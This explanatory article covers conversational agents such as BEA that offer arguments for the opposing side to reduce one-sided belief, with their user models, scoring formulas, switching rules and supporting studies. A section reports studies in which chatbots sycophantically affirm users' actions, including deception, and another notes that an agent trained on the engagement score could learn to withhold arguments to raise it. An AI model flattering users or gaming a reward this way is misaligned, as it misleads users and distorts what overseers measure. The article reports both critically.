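# Conversational agents that argue the other side to reduce one-sided belief

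## Why people hear one side, and why a chatbot might argue the other

Some conversational agents, programs that talk with people by text or speech, give users who are hearing only one side of a question arguments for the other side. Researchers built the earlier agents around fixed collections of arguments that people had written and sorted. Newer agents use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, to write arguments during the conversation. The hope is that users will judge a question better after hearing the case against their own view, whatever they conclude.

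Suppose a user is considering the claim that marriage is an outdated institution. The user asks the agent for an argument in favour, and the agent replies that couples can now raise children and share property without marrying. The user asks for a second argument in favour, then a third. At the fourth request, the agent instead offers an argument against the claim, perhaps that a public promise makes couples less likely to separate after a bad year, and asks what the user thinks of it.

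The claim about marriage comes from *Towards Modelling Self-imposed Filter Bubbles in Argumentative Dialogue Systems* (Aicher, Minker and Ultes, 2022), which used it in a system called BEA, short for "Building Engaging Argumentation". The system drew on 72 items from a debating website: the claim itself, ten main arguments about it, and 61 further points that support or attack the points above them. Users could ask for arguments for or against, say which ones they preferred, and leave once they had heard ten. In that version, the user alone directed the conversation. An agent that argues the other side takes over some of that control, so its designers have to decide when it may do so and on what evidence about the user.

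The *stance* of a person or an argument is its position on a claim, which can be for, against or neutral. A user's *lean* is the side the user favours, whether the user has stated it or the system has inferred it. There is nothing wrong with having a lean, and someone who has weighed both sides of the marriage question may firmly favour one. The agents address *one-sided belief*, which a person holds after hearing, or giving weight to, mainly the arguments for one side.

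The usual explanation for one-sided belief is *confirmation bias*. Aicher and colleagues use psychologist Raymond Nickerson's 1998 definition, which is seeking or interpreting evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". Either seeking or interpreting can be biased without the other, and researchers disagree about which is. Jones and Sugden let people choose what information to buy before making a decision, and found bias both in what people acquired and in how they used it. The three studies in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* found instead that prior preferences had no effect on which information people looked up, and the subjects mostly said they were looking for a balance of good and bad points. But they still judged what they found in a way that favoured the option they preferred, both before and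 after choosing.

This disagreement matters to designers. If the bias is in how people search for arguments, an agent can largely correct it by supplying the ones they missed, but if the bias is in how people judge arguments, a user can hear every argument the agent has and remain just as one-sided.

### Bubbles that people make for themselves

In public discussion, people tend to blame algorithms for narrow exposure. In 2011 Eli Pariser named one such effect the "filter bubble", in which software selects content based on a person's past behaviour online, so that they see fewer and fewer opposing views. An echo chamber is a social setting, such as a forum, where people meet only opinions that match their own. A *self-imposed filter bubble* instead comes from the user's own choices about which search results to open, which to skip and which argument to ask for next.

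These causes can reinforce each other, since a recommendation algorithm learns from people's choices. However, the evidence for the algorithmic and social explanations is weaker than their fame suggests. Several empirical studies indicate that echo chambers are smaller than people commonly believe, and some contradict the filter bubble hypothesis outright. *Self-imposed Filter Bubble Model for Argumentative Dialogues* (Aicher, Kornmüller and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Bakshy and colleagues, who concluded that individual choice affects whether people meet differing views more than algorithmic curation does.

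If that is right, many visitors would still read only half of a website's feed even if the site made it perfectly even-handed. A conversation gives designers slightly more opportunity to address this, because the system can detect each request for another argument on the same side and respond to it in its next turn.

### Defending a view and examining it

Getting someone to hear an argument is easier than getting them to think about it. Work on these agents mostly explains the difference with the *elaboration likelihood model*, a framework that Petty and other psychologists developed to explain persuasion. According to the model, people process a message in one of two ways. On the central route, they examine it carefully and fit it into what they already know about the subject. On the peripheral route, they hardly examine the content and may rely on superficial cues, such as how confident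 the speaker sounds or how many points the speaker makes. Either route can change attitudes.

Which route a person takes depends on motivation and ability. Someone about to get married has a reason to think hard about arguments on marriage, and someone who knows a little divorce law can better test an argument about it. Aicher and colleagues infer that peripheral processing makes people more likely to stay stuck in a self-imposed bubble. Their four-part model of the user therefore includes personal relevance and knowledge, along with a score for how evenly the user explores the two sides.

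The elaboration likelihood model implies that a change of opinion, though easy to measure, is a poor indicator of whether the agent helped. A user may change their mind by the peripheral route, because the agent was fluent and the user was tired, while another user may keep the same opinion after testing it properly.

Aicher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Richard Paul's distinction between weak and strong critical thinking. People who think critically in the weak sense consider other positions but keep defending their own without reflecting on it. Critical thinking in the strong sense includes applying the same scrutiny to oneself. This takes effort, and many people have little inclination to think hard (psychologists call this inclination "need for cognition"). A system that confronts users with an opposing stance might therefore lead them to defend their own view instead of reflecting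 on it.

Suppose two users hear the argument about the public promise. One looks for a flaw, finds one and stops. The other finds the same flaw, then wonders whether the three arguments they liked have similar flaws. A system that records only which arguments each user has heard would have identical records for both.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than current chatbots and comes from two neighbouring fields, decision support and recommender systems. In decision support, Hsieh Hong Huang and various co-authors studied people making investment decisions. An investor who likes a share tends to look for good news about it. In *How to Better Reduce Confirmation Bias?*, Huang, Parolia and Shih (2010) started from earlier evidence that counter-arguments, or evidence against a person's preferred belief, reduce confirmation bias. They separated counter-arguments into two types and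 examined the effects of each in different stock investment contexts, aiming to show that different decisions call for different types.

In 2012 Huang, Hsu and Ku proposed computer-mediated counter-argument as a remedy for confirmation bias in decision making. The computer argues against whatever the decision maker favours. They warned that too many counter-arguments can annoy and confuse people, a warning that Aicher and colleagues repeat. Huang and colleagues concluded that an intelligent system is needed to adapt the frequency, timing and choice of counter-arguments. A program that objects to every message a user sends would not adapt the frequency, and probably not the timing or choice either. Much of the later work on agents that switch sides is an attempt to build a system that adapts all three.

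Christina Schwind and Jürgen Buder came to a similar idea through education. Recommender systems, the software that suggests films and books, normally suggest more of what a person already likes. In 2012, Schwind and Buder proposed using *preference-inconsistent recommendations*, which direct learners to information that contradicts their preferences, to prompt critical thinking. In *The Case for Preference-Inconsistent Recommendations*, Schwind and Buder (2014) summarise their experiments and conclude that such recommendations reduce bias in how people select, elaborate and evaluate information.

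This result is encouraging because it covers how people judge evidence as well as how they search for it. It came with qualifications, some of which appear in the titles of the underlying papers. The subtitle of a 2012 paper is about when preference-inconsistent recommendations are effective "and when not". An earlier paper on users' reactions is called "I will do it, but I don't like it".

*Factors in Recommending Contrarian Content* (2017) describes research by Graells-Garrido and colleagues, who found in 2013 that merely displaying contrarian content has a negative emotional effect. They built a visual interface that recommended people with a range of stances, and a year later they proposed looking for intermediary topics that might interest both sides. The same review mentions a more direct approach, a browser widget that measured the bias in people's news reading. Once users had seen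 their own bias, they were willing to change their views slightly.

Opposing material can also have no measurable effect. In *Towards Healthy Engagement with Online Debates*, 212 people saw an online debate in one of four forms. One had no summary of the arguments, and the other three had a summary with a suggestion to read it that was neutral, tailored to the person or picked at random from the persuasive ones. The researchers found no evidence that the summary or the tailored suggestions helped people recall arguments against their own attitude. A summary at the side of a page is easy to ignore. An agent can put the opposing argument in its next reply, where the user will at least notice it, but this study gives no reason to expect that the user will remember it any better.

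### Helping someone explore, or trying to win

Many systems that argue were built to defeat or persuade the person they argue with. IBM Debater, which Slonim and colleagues described in 2021, competes with humans in formal debates. Chalaguine and Hunter designed a chatbot to convince people to vaccinate against COVID-19, and in related work they tried to persuade users by drawing on crowdsourced arguments and taking account of the users' concerns. Unlike these *persuasive* agents, BEA is *cooperative*. It has no side of its own and is meant to help the user explore the arguments in both directions.

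Both kinds of agent may use the same sentence, so users cannot always tell them apart by wording. A better test is how the agent would respond to someone with a different view. A cooperative agent that offers an argument for marriage to someone who leans against it would offer an argument against marriage to someone who leans towards it, whereas the vaccine chatbot argues for vaccination to everyone. The two also differ in what counts as success. The vaccine chatbot succeeds when people decide to vaccinate, but a cooperative agent can succeed without changing the user's opinion.

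Aicher and colleagues chose cooperation partly because Villarroel and colleagues found in 2016 that dialogue aimed at consensus is much more likely than persuasive dialogue to resolve differences over what the evidence shows and to correct wrong or partial readings of it. That supports the choice, but the finding is about styles of dialogue, so experiments on chatbots are needed to test whether a cooperative chatbot does better than a persuasive one. The two approaches are also hard to separate in practice. Some later experiments used an *opposing chatbot*, which was instructed to argue against the user's stance throughout the conversation. It behaves like a debater even when the researchers only want people to reconsider.

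### What ordinary chatbots do

This was a specialist concern when few people discussed their opinions with a machine. Many now do, and the chatbots they use tend to agree with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading language models with people who answered the same requests for advice. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than the humans did, even when the requests involved deception or illegality. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

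A *sycophantic chatbot* affirms its users whether or not they deserve it. Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants and found that a single interaction with such a chatbot left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair conflicts.

A preprint of the same research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, describes a live experiment with 800 people. Each participant recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to make amends than those who talked to the other version. They also rated its responses as 9% better in quality,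 trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Companies that train models on user approval therefore have a commercial reason to keep them sycophantic, and an agent that argues the other side has to work against users' preference for sycophantic responses.

In an exploratory analysis in the preprint, the sycophantic chatbot's replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's side of it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this narrower focus may be part of the reason users became less willing to make amends.

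These figures may not apply to debates about marriage or taxation. The experiments concerned personal conflicts and measured whether a model endorsed what someone had done, not whether it agreed with an opinion on a public question. The human answers came largely from popular Reddit replies and advice columnists, so they reflect American norms. The preprint appeared in October 2025, and companies have released newer models since.

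A more direct comparison, on public questions, had a much less alarming result. *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment in which 194 people researched one of four familiar topics: social media, vegetarianism, school uniforms or a ban on bottled water. Some used a search engine and others used a chatbot running on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. Before and after their research, participants listed all the arguments they could think of on both sides and explained their own position. The researchers expected the chatbot users to learn less.

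| Outcome | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed afterwards (mean) | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Critical reasoning, scored 0 to 4 (mean) | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| Attitude unchanged | 67.7% | 66.3% |
| Certainty, rated 1 to 5 (mean) | 4.36 | 4.37 |
| Time spent with the tool (mean) | 329 seconds | 479 seconds |

The two groups hardly differed in anything except time. The sample was slightly smaller than the planned 202 people, a number chosen to detect a moderate effect, so the study could have missed a small one. The topics were also old, and most people already know the main arguments about them. Yu and colleagues compare their result with a set of studies by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people who learned from language models gained shallower knowledge than people who searched the web.

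Still, the experiment counts against the idea that talking to a chatbot in itself makes people one-sided. In the logs, both tools generally gave comprehensive information on the topics. Participants' prior attitudes seemed to matter more. With both tools, those with strong attitudes found fewer new arguments and reasoned less well about their position than those who were undecided or only mildly inclined. The researchers treat this pattern as exploratory, and it cannot show that strong attitudes cause weak reasoning. But it suggests that the people with the most to gain from an opposing argument are also the least likely to make much use of balanced information, which is a reason for an agent to find out where a user stands before deciding what to offer.

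## Measuring how one-sidedly a user is exploring a topic

An agent can estimate where a user stands by asking, by interpreting what the user types or says, or by counting which arguments the user requests. These methods measure slightly different things. People can usually report their opinion, but they are worse at reporting how one-sidedly they have explored a topic. Someone may say, when asked, that they think marriage is outdated, without noticing that they have spent twenty minutes hearing only arguments for that view. An agent meant to correct one-sided exploration needs to measure both.

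### What people report about themselves

Aicher and colleagues, who designed BEA, began with questionnaires. In November 2021, they recruited 292 people in the UK, the US and Australia through a crowdsourcing platform and asked them to use the system until they had heard enough to form a well-founded opinion on the marriage claim. The researchers discarded 90 records, including those of people who contradicted themselves on control questions or rushed through the final questionnaire in under two minutes. Of the remaining 202 people, 104 chose their moves from a drop-down menu and 98 spoke. Conversations lasted almost 32 minutes on average, and 27 people stopped as soon as they had heard the minimum of ten arguments.

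Participants answered the same questions before and after the conversation, on scales from 1 to 5:

| Question | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in arguments supporting the claim | 3.50 | 3.35 |
| Interest in arguments attacking the claim | 3.44 | 3.29 |
| Own knowledge of the topic | 3.32 | 3.46 |
| Share of BEA's arguments that contradict what they knew | 2.85 | 2.83 |
| Agreement with the claim | 2.65 | 2.94 |
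| Interest in the topic | 3.40 | 3.32 |

The changes in knowledge, agreement and interest in supporting arguments were statistically significant. Participants also rated how relevant ten subtopics were to the debate. Most of these ratings rose slightly, but only the increase for law, from 3.62 to 3.77, was statistically significant. Participants tended to find a subtopic more relevant when they had heard more arguments on it.

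Everyone in the study used the same argument collection and there was no comparison group, so these ratings cannot show which users were exploring one-sidedly. Participants said they were about equally interested in both sides, but in the menu version 28.5% of their moves were requests for a supporting argument and 14.6% were requests for a contradicting one. In the speech version the figures were 30.9% and 22.7%. Aicher and colleagues concluded that a system should judge a user's even-handedness mainly from behaviour.

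That conclusion seems right, but the request figures are hard to interpret. In BEA, users ask for support or contradiction of the argument they are currently viewing, which may itself be an argument against the main claim. Some of the imbalance may arise because people ask "why?" more readily than "why not?". Participants also began slightly against the claim on average, at 2.65 on a scale where 3 is neutral, yet heard significantly more arguments for it than against it. As a group, then, they do not seem to have been seeking confirmation, although some individuals may have been. Counting requests is a weak measure of confirmation bias unless the system also records which side the user favours.

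### Interpreting what a user types

Users reveal more by typing freely than by clicking on a menu, provided the system can interpret what they type. Abro, Rach and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Language Understanding for Argumentative Dialogue Systems in the Opinion Building Domain*, built a component that interprets typed input for BEA. It first classifies the user's intent as one of six: prefer an argument, reject one, ask for more about one, go back a level, ask for their own current stance, or end the conversation. If the intent refers to an argument, the component then identifies which one.

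Suppose BEA has just presented three arguments: that people see marriage as the best way to raise children, that the existence of marriage implies same-sex couples and single parents are less able to raise them, and that it is ridiculous to think marriage undermines other ways of raising children. The user replies that they do not believe this is the best way to raise children. The component classifies the reply as a rejection. It then turns the reply and each argument into a vector, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and picks the argument whose vector is closest to the reply's. Here it should pick the first argument. The task is manageable because the only candidates are the arguments BEA has just presented.

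To train and test the component, Abro and colleagues collected 1,616 usable sentences from 200 native speakers in the UK and 143 from 15 Chinese postgraduate students. They trained the classifier on debates about nuclear weapons and violent video games, then tested it on the marriage debate. It worked on this new topic and with the non-native speakers. However, the participants were paraphrasing messages the researchers gave them, such as agreement with a particular argument. People who are thinking aloud often half-agree or start sentences with "yes, but", and none of the six options fits those responses well. The component also detects only opinions about BEA's own arguments. A user's new argument against marriage doesn't affect the estimate of their lean, though it may be the clearest evidence in the conversation.

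BEA converts these reactions into a numerical stance. In the version that Aicher and colleagues described in 2022, each argument carries a weight between 0 and 1. Rejecting an argument sets its weight to 0, and indifference sets it to 0.5. Preferring an argument sets its weight to

w = m + (h / a) × (1 − m)

where m is the greatest strength among the arguments that share its parent in the collection (its siblings), h is the number of siblings the user has heard, and a is the number that exist. If m is 0.6 and the user has heard two of four siblings, the preferred argument gets a weight of 0.8. If the user has heard all four, it gets 1. A preference therefore counts for more when the user knows the alternatives. The system recalculates the strength of each argument above, level by level, until it reaches the main claim, where the result is the user's overall stance.

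One number for the whole question is coarse, since someone may value the legal protection of marriage but dislike its religious side. *How Different, or Different How?* (2026) examines how finely a dialogue system should represent stance when it selects alternative views.

### Counting requests in an argument tree

The model that Aicher and colleagues published in 2023 relies mainly on counting. It requires a fixed set of arguments, because a system can identify what a user has skipped only if it has a record of what was available. BEA's 72 items form an *argument tree*, with the marriage claim at the top and every other item attached to exactly one item above it. Some branches are five levels deep and others ten.

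Experts also sorted the arguments by hand into ten *subtopic clusters*: law, religion, children, divorce, remarriage, social acceptance, relationship stability, harmful relationships, partners' expectations and commitments, and alternative kinds of relationship and parenthood. An argument can belong to several clusters, and it inherits the clusters of everything above it in its branch. A point about custody law that supports an argument about children would count under both law and children. Aicher and colleagues preferred manual sorting partly because simple clustering software puts each item into a single group, which works poorly for arguments.

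Whether an argument supports or opposes the marriage claim depends on all the arguments above it in its branch. If one argument attacks the claim and a second attacks the first, the second favours the claim. A user three levels down who asks for a counter-argument may therefore be asking for something they already agree with. The model's main score uses each argument's side on the marriage claim and ignores whether it supports or attacks the argument directly above it.

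Every relevant move that a user makes updates one or more parts of the model:

| User's move | Part of the model it updates |
|---|---|
| Ask for a supporting argument | Reflective user engagement, true knowledge |
| Ask for an attacking argument | Reflective user engagement, true knowledge |
| Ask the system to suggest an argument | Reflective user engagement, true knowledge |
| Prefer the current argument | Reflective user engagement |
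| Reject the current argument | Reflective user engagement |
| Say the argument is already known | Initial true knowledge |
| Say the argument is incorrect | False knowledge |

This list includes preferring and rejecting, but the formula for reflective user engagement has no term for either. They could affect the score only by changing which side counts as the user's own.

The model treats unheard arguments as ones the user chose not to hear. To justify this assumption, BEA displays the current branch beside the conversation, with visited arguments in green and unheard ones in blue. Users can therefore see that unheard arguments remain, but people also stop because they are tired or have somewhere to be. In the 2023 test, most participants heard between 20 and 30 arguments, and it would be unfair to treat the 40 or more that remained as evidence of a closed mind.

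### Scoring engagement within a subtopic

*Reflective user engagement* is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully and evenly a user has heard both sides. Aicher, Minker and Ultes (2021) proposed the first version in *Determination of Reflective User Engagement in Argumentative Dialogue Systems*. Other researchers had measured engagement with questionnaires, eye tracking or time spent on a page, but Aicher and colleagues wanted a score that a system could calculate from the user's actions during the conversation. They planned to use it as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions raise a numerical reward. The formula's details matter because an agent trained this way would also learn to exploit its flaws.

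The score relies on *pairs*. In the 2023 version, a pair is any argument for the main claim together with any argument against it from the same subtopic cluster. The two need not answer each other. The score for a cluster is

r = α × (pairs heard / pairs available) + g × (1 − α) × s

The designer sets the pair weight α between 0 and 1. The term s credits arguments heard without a partner, and the switch g, which is either 1 or 0, can cancel this credit.

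The switch depends on the user's stated lean. Once the user has heard at least one pair, g is 1 as long as the number of own-side arguments they have heard exceeds the number of opposing ones by no more than two or the number of single arguments still unheard, whichever is smaller. The same limit applies in a cluster with no pairs. If the cluster has pairs but the user has not completed one, g is 1 only when they have heard more opposing arguments than own-side ones.

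The value of s depends on the cluster. Some clusters have more arguments on one side than the other, so that a few can never have a partner. There, s is at first the share of these single arguments that the user has heard. A user who goes further on their own side gets a fixed, reduced credit, and one who goes further on the opposing side gets credit for the share of opposing arguments covered. In a cluster made up entirely of pairs, s is 0 unless the user has heard more opposing arguments than own-side ones. In that case

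s = (opposing arguments heard − pairs heard) / (opposing arguments available − pairs heard)

with an optional multiplier that Aicher and colleagues set to 1 as a starting point.

A cluster with four supporting and four opposing arguments has four pairs. Suppose α is 0.5 and a user has heard three arguments on their own side and one on the other, which completes one pair. Since s is 0, the score is 0.5 × 1/4, or 0.125. If the user then hears two more arguments from the other side, they have completed three pairs and the score is 0.375. In this example, the score rises as the user hears a more balanced set of arguments, as it should.

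The user then hears the fourth opposing argument. Their three pairs are still worth 0.375, but s becomes (4 − 3) / (4 − 3) = 1, which adds 0.5 and raises the score to 0.875. Finally, the user asks for the last unheard argument, which is on their own side. All four pairs are now complete and no opposing argument is left over, so s returns to 0 and the score drops to 0.5. By the printed formula, a user who has heard every argument gets a lower engagement score than one who skipped an argument.

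| Own-side arguments heard | Opposing arguments heard | Score, 2023 formula with α = 0.5 | Score, 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last column applies the 2021 formula to the same eight arguments. That formula counted pairs by level instead of by cluster, so the column assumes that all eight arguments sit under one parent in the tree. The 2021 formula avoids the problem with a special rule that sets α to 1 where every argument has a partner, so a user who has heard all eight arguments scores 1. The 2023 formula has no such rule and gives that user 0.5, the same score it gives a user who has heard only the opposing side.

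A higher pair weight would only partly fix this. In this cluster, hearing every argument gives the highest score only if α exceeds 0.8, and that score is α itself, which is still below 1. Larger clusters need a higher weight, above 10/11 for a cluster of ten pairs. Since Aicher and colleagues describe 1 as the opposite of a strong bubble, they may have intended a user who has heard every argument to score 1 and handled that case separately in their software. If they did not handle it separately, an agent trained to maximise this score would learn to withhold the last argument on the user's own side.

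The 2023 version gives extra credit for opposing arguments because its designers reason that exploring the other side takes more effort. It therefore requires data on which side the user leans toward. The 2021 version doesn't require this because it treats the two sides alike.

This change has a drawback for neutral users. If someone says they are indifferent, the model counts the unpaired arguments they hear as agreeing with them. Aicher and colleagues call this a conservative assumption, and it does stop a neutral user from earning the extra credit by hearing only one side. But two people can then hear the same seven arguments, three for the claim and four against, and get very different scores. A user who initially said they favoured the claim would score 0.875, while one who said they were undecided would score 0.375, because the model would count the fourth argument against the claim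 as agreeing with the undecided user.

Something similar happens when users change their minds. They can update their stated view at any time, which swaps the two sides in the formula. Suppose the user who scored 0.875 finds the opposing arguments convincing and tells the system so. Four of the arguments they have heard now count as supporting their view and three as opposing it, so their score drops to 0.375 even though the way they explored the topic hasn't changed. A system could avoid this by scoring each argument against the view the user held when they heard it.

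### Relevance and knowledge

The other three parts of the model are simpler. *Personal relevance* comes from asking. When the conversation leaves a subtopic, a pop-up window asks how far the user agrees that it is personally relevant to them in this debate, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". The score is

pr = rating / 5

so the lowest possible value is 0.2. The designers wait for a change of subtopic in order not to annoy people, but a conversation that moves through ten subtopics will still contain plenty of interruptions. They have little choice, since they know of no way to infer relevance from behaviour.

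*True knowledge* is the share of a cluster's arguments that the user has heard:

tk = arguments heard / arguments in the cluster

The model also records an initial value, the share of arguments that the user says they already knew. In the 2022 study, true knowledge meant what people already knew, but Aicher, Kornmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Breaking the Self-imposed Filter Bubble in Argumentative Dialogues*, subtract the known arguments from those heard, so that the score reflects only new information. If a divorce lawyer listens to all the arguments about divorce and reports already knowing every one, the lawyer scores 1 under the formula above but 0 after the subtraction. Since low values indicate a bubble, the subtraction makes the best-informed user appear to need the most help.

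*False knowledge* depends on n, the number of times the user has told the system that an argument in the cluster is incorrect:

fk = 1 / (1 + 0.5n)

The name is misleading because a high score means little false belief. A user who never objects scores 1. One objection lowers the score to 0.67, two to 0.5 and three to 0.4. The 0.5 in the formula is a starting value that designers can adjust, for instance to suit the size of the cluster.

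This is the weakest part of the model, because it assumes that whenever a user and the database disagree, the user is wrong. Aicher and colleagues openly write that the stored information is "defined as factually accurate". The marriage database comes from a debating website and contains arguments that contradict one another, so this assumption is less reasonable here than it would be for a list of chemical elements. Abro and colleagues use three arguments about raising children as an example. One claims that marriage casts doubt on other kinds of family, and another replies that this sort of idea is ridiculous, so nobody can consistently accept both. A user who thinks one of them is mistaken, or who notices that a statistic is out of date, may be reasoning well.

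The effect on the score depends on how the user words the objection. If users say they disagree with an argument, the system can treat this as a rejection, which leaves false knowledge unchanged. If they say the argument is untrue, the system records a false belief. People do not distinguish between these statements in ordinary conversation. The 2022 questionnaire had a related problem, since it asked what share of BEA's arguments contradicted arguments participants already knew. Two true arguments can support opposite conclusions, and the researchers acknowledged that participants might not take "contradicting" to mean "false".

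### From ten clusters to one estimate

For each subtopic cluster, the model collects the four scores into a vector, (pr, r, tk, fk). A user might have (0.8, 0.125, 0.5, 1) for children: the subtopic matters to them, the arguments they have heard come mostly from one side, they have heard half of all its arguments, and they have not called any of them false. Because each cluster has its own scores, an agent can detect that a user is even-handed about divorce but one-sided about religion, where an opposing argument might be useful.

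The model then combines the clusters into one vector for the whole debate. For relevance and the two kinds of knowledge, it takes a plain average. For reflective user engagement it takes a weighted average, in which clusters count for more if they contain more arguments and if the user has gone deeper into them. The printed version uses two fractions as weights, but their denominators are the same for every cluster and cancel out. What remains is

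RUE = Σ(d × n × r) / Σ(d × n)

where, for each cluster, n is the number of arguments it contains and d is the median depth in the tree of those the user has heard. The reason for including depth is that arguments near the top are general and those further down are more detailed.

Suppose there are only two clusters, law and children. Law has eight arguments, a median depth of 2 and a score of 0.125. Children has twelve arguments, a median depth of 3 and a score of 0.5. Their weights are 16 and 36, so the combined score is 20/52, or about 0.38. A plain average would be 0.31. The combined score is higher because the children cluster, which the user explored more even-handedly, has more weight.

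Subtopics the user has never opened have no median depth, so the formula does not define their weight. If a user has heard nothing about religion, for example, setting its missing depth to 0 removes religion from the average, so avoiding the whole subtopic does not lower the engagement score. The average for true knowledge would still fall, which is one reason to keep several measures. The length of the combined vector gives an overall estimate, and a short vector indicates a high probability that the user is in a self-imposed filter bubble.

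### Testing the model on 102 people

To test whether these scores behave sensibly, Aicher and colleagues ran an online study with 102 native English speakers in 2023. Fifty-three people used an *interest policy*, which always gave them an argument from the side they requested and chose subtopics based on their apparent interests and preferences. The other 49 received random arguments they had not yet heard, whatever they asked for. Participants had to request at least ten arguments, and the researchers did not tell them about the model. Before the conversation, the two groups had similar opinions on marriage and similar interest in it. The researchers expected the interest policy to leave more people in a bubble.

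| Score, averaged over clusters | Interest policy | Random choice | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective user engagement | 0.205 | 0.321 | 0.003 |
| Personal relevance | 0.763 | 0.764 | 0.306 |
| True knowledge | 0.337 | 0.512 | below 0.001 |
| False knowledge (high means few objections) | 0.863 | 0.924 | 0.034 |

Three of the four scores differed in the expected direction, with medium effects for engagement and true knowledge and a small effect for false knowledge. Conversations lasted about 38 minutes on average. Five people in the interest group and two in the random group left as soon as they had heard ten arguments.

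The engagement result is less impressive than its p-value suggests. The score rises when people hear opposing arguments, and the random policy showed people 38% more of them than the interest policy did. The designers defined reflective user engagement as the user's interest in scrutinising arguments and exploring other views, but the software selected the arguments that the random group heard. The test therefore shows that the score responds to a more varied supply of arguments. It gives little reason to think that users with high scores were more reflective, and the experiment did not separately test how well people reasoned, which could have settled the matter.

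Personal relevance hardly distinguished the groups. The difference was significant in only three of the ten clusters, with p-values between 0.037 and 0.048, and a few such results can appear by chance in ten comparisons. In these three clusters, lower relevance in the interest group coincided with more rejected arguments and more claims that arguments were false. Aicher and colleagues suggest that people rate a subtopic as less relevant when it contains arguments they disagree with. If so, relevance partly results from the bias that the model uses it to predict, and it may be a poor guide to how motivated someone is to think about the subtopic, which the designers intended it to measure.

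When people in the interest group came across opposing arguments, they called them false significantly more often than people in the random group did. Across the whole study, participants with the lowest engagement scores, those below 0.15, made 73% of all claims that an argument was incorrect. This fits the view that bias lies partly in how people judge arguments, since these users dismissed the other side even when they heard it. The data cannot show whether people object because they have heard little of the other side or avoid the other side because they already think it is wrong.

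During the conversation, 5 of the 53 people in the interest group (9%) switched sides on the marriage question, compared with 11 of the 49 in the random group (22%). A standard two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference is suggestive, but chance could plausibly explain it. In 85% of switches, the person's engagement score was very high. A switch does not show that someone's judgement improved, and participants were not asked why they had changed their minds.

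The test also covered only one topic, which the researchers chose because its arguments were numerous, balanced and of good quality. On a question where one side has far more or far better arguments, an even count would be a less reliable sign of good exploration. Aicher and colleagues still used the average scores of these two groups as thresholds for an agent that intervenes.

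## Deciding when to switch to the opposing side

Once an agent has estimated how one-sidedly a user is exploring a question, it still needs a *switching rule* to decide whether to give the argument the user asked for or an opposing one. An agent that switches too early may correct someone who was about to ask for the other side anyway, but the user may leave before seeing the other side if the agent waits too long.

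The rule Aicher and colleagues published in 2023 compares the length of the user's four-part vector with two thresholds from the online study of 102 people. The lower threshold is the average under the interest policy, and the upper threshold is the average under random selection.

### The 2023 rule step by step

1. Grant the user's first five requests for an argument, whichever side they ask for.
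2. After that, recalculate the vector on every turn and compare its length with the two margins.
3. If the length is below the lower margin, give the available argument that most widens the user's exploration.
4. If the length is between the margins, use the changes in the vector over the last three turns to decide between the requested argument and one that widens exploration.
5. If the length is above the upper margin, grant the request, unless the vector shrank on the previous turn.

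The agent does not interfere during the first five requests, so that it can observe how the user explores. Step 4, as printed, does not specify which changes lead the agent to intervene. The natural reading is that the agent gives users what they asked for if their vector has been growing.

When the agent considers departing from a request, it looks only at arguments closely related to the requested one, so that its reply still makes sense. These must either be siblings of the requested argument in the argument tree or share as many of its subtopic clusters as possible. The agent calculates what the user's engagement and true knowledge would be after hearing each candidate or the requested argument, then presents the argument that gives the highest values. Because the requested argument can also be chosen, a user below the lower margin who asks for the other side will often get it.

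As a side effect, the comparison tends to make the agent favour small subtopics when it has a choice. In BEA's collection, the law cluster has only 6 arguments and the children cluster has 22, but the overall score gives both equal weight. One new argument therefore adds more to the score in the law cluster, where it raises true knowledge by 1/6, than in the children cluster, where it raises it by 1/22.

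The agent can optimise only two scores in advance, engagement and true knowledge, because both depend on which arguments the user has heard. Personal relevance and false knowledge depend on how the user reacts afterwards. If either of these falls for a subtopic, the agent gives that subtopic more weight to counteract the fall. A user who has just rated religion as irrelevant may therefore hear more about it. *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a study of an agent that starts conversations about daily planning, found that the agent's insistence on its own conversational goals undermined the experience. The researchers instead suggest moving to another topic when users do not respond well.

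Whenever BEA overrides a request, it explains why. In a sample dialogue by Aicher and colleagues, a user who has repeatedly asked for attacking arguments asks for another. BEA suggests also considering the opposing view, then argues that marriage matters less because religion is in decline. Users speak to BEA in this version, so without the explanation they might assume it had misheard them. The researchers also told participants beforehand that BEA might make its own suggestions and that they could return to the previous argument.

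### One user over eight turns

Suppose a debate has a single subtopic, with eight arguments for the claim and eight against. The user favours the claim, has rated the subtopic 3 out of 5 for relevance (a score of 0.6) and keeps asking for supporting arguments. As in the earlier examples, the pair weight α is 0.5. The margins, calculated from the published group means, are 1.22 and 1.34.

| Turn | User asks for | Agent gives | Engagement | True knowledge | Vector length afterwards |
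|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Support | Support | 0 | 0.06 to 0.31 | 1.17 to 1.21 |
| 6 | Support | Opposition, with an explanation | 0.06 | 0.38 | 1.23 |
| 7 | Support | Support | 0.06 | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| 8 | Support | Support | 0.06 | 0.50 | 1.27 |

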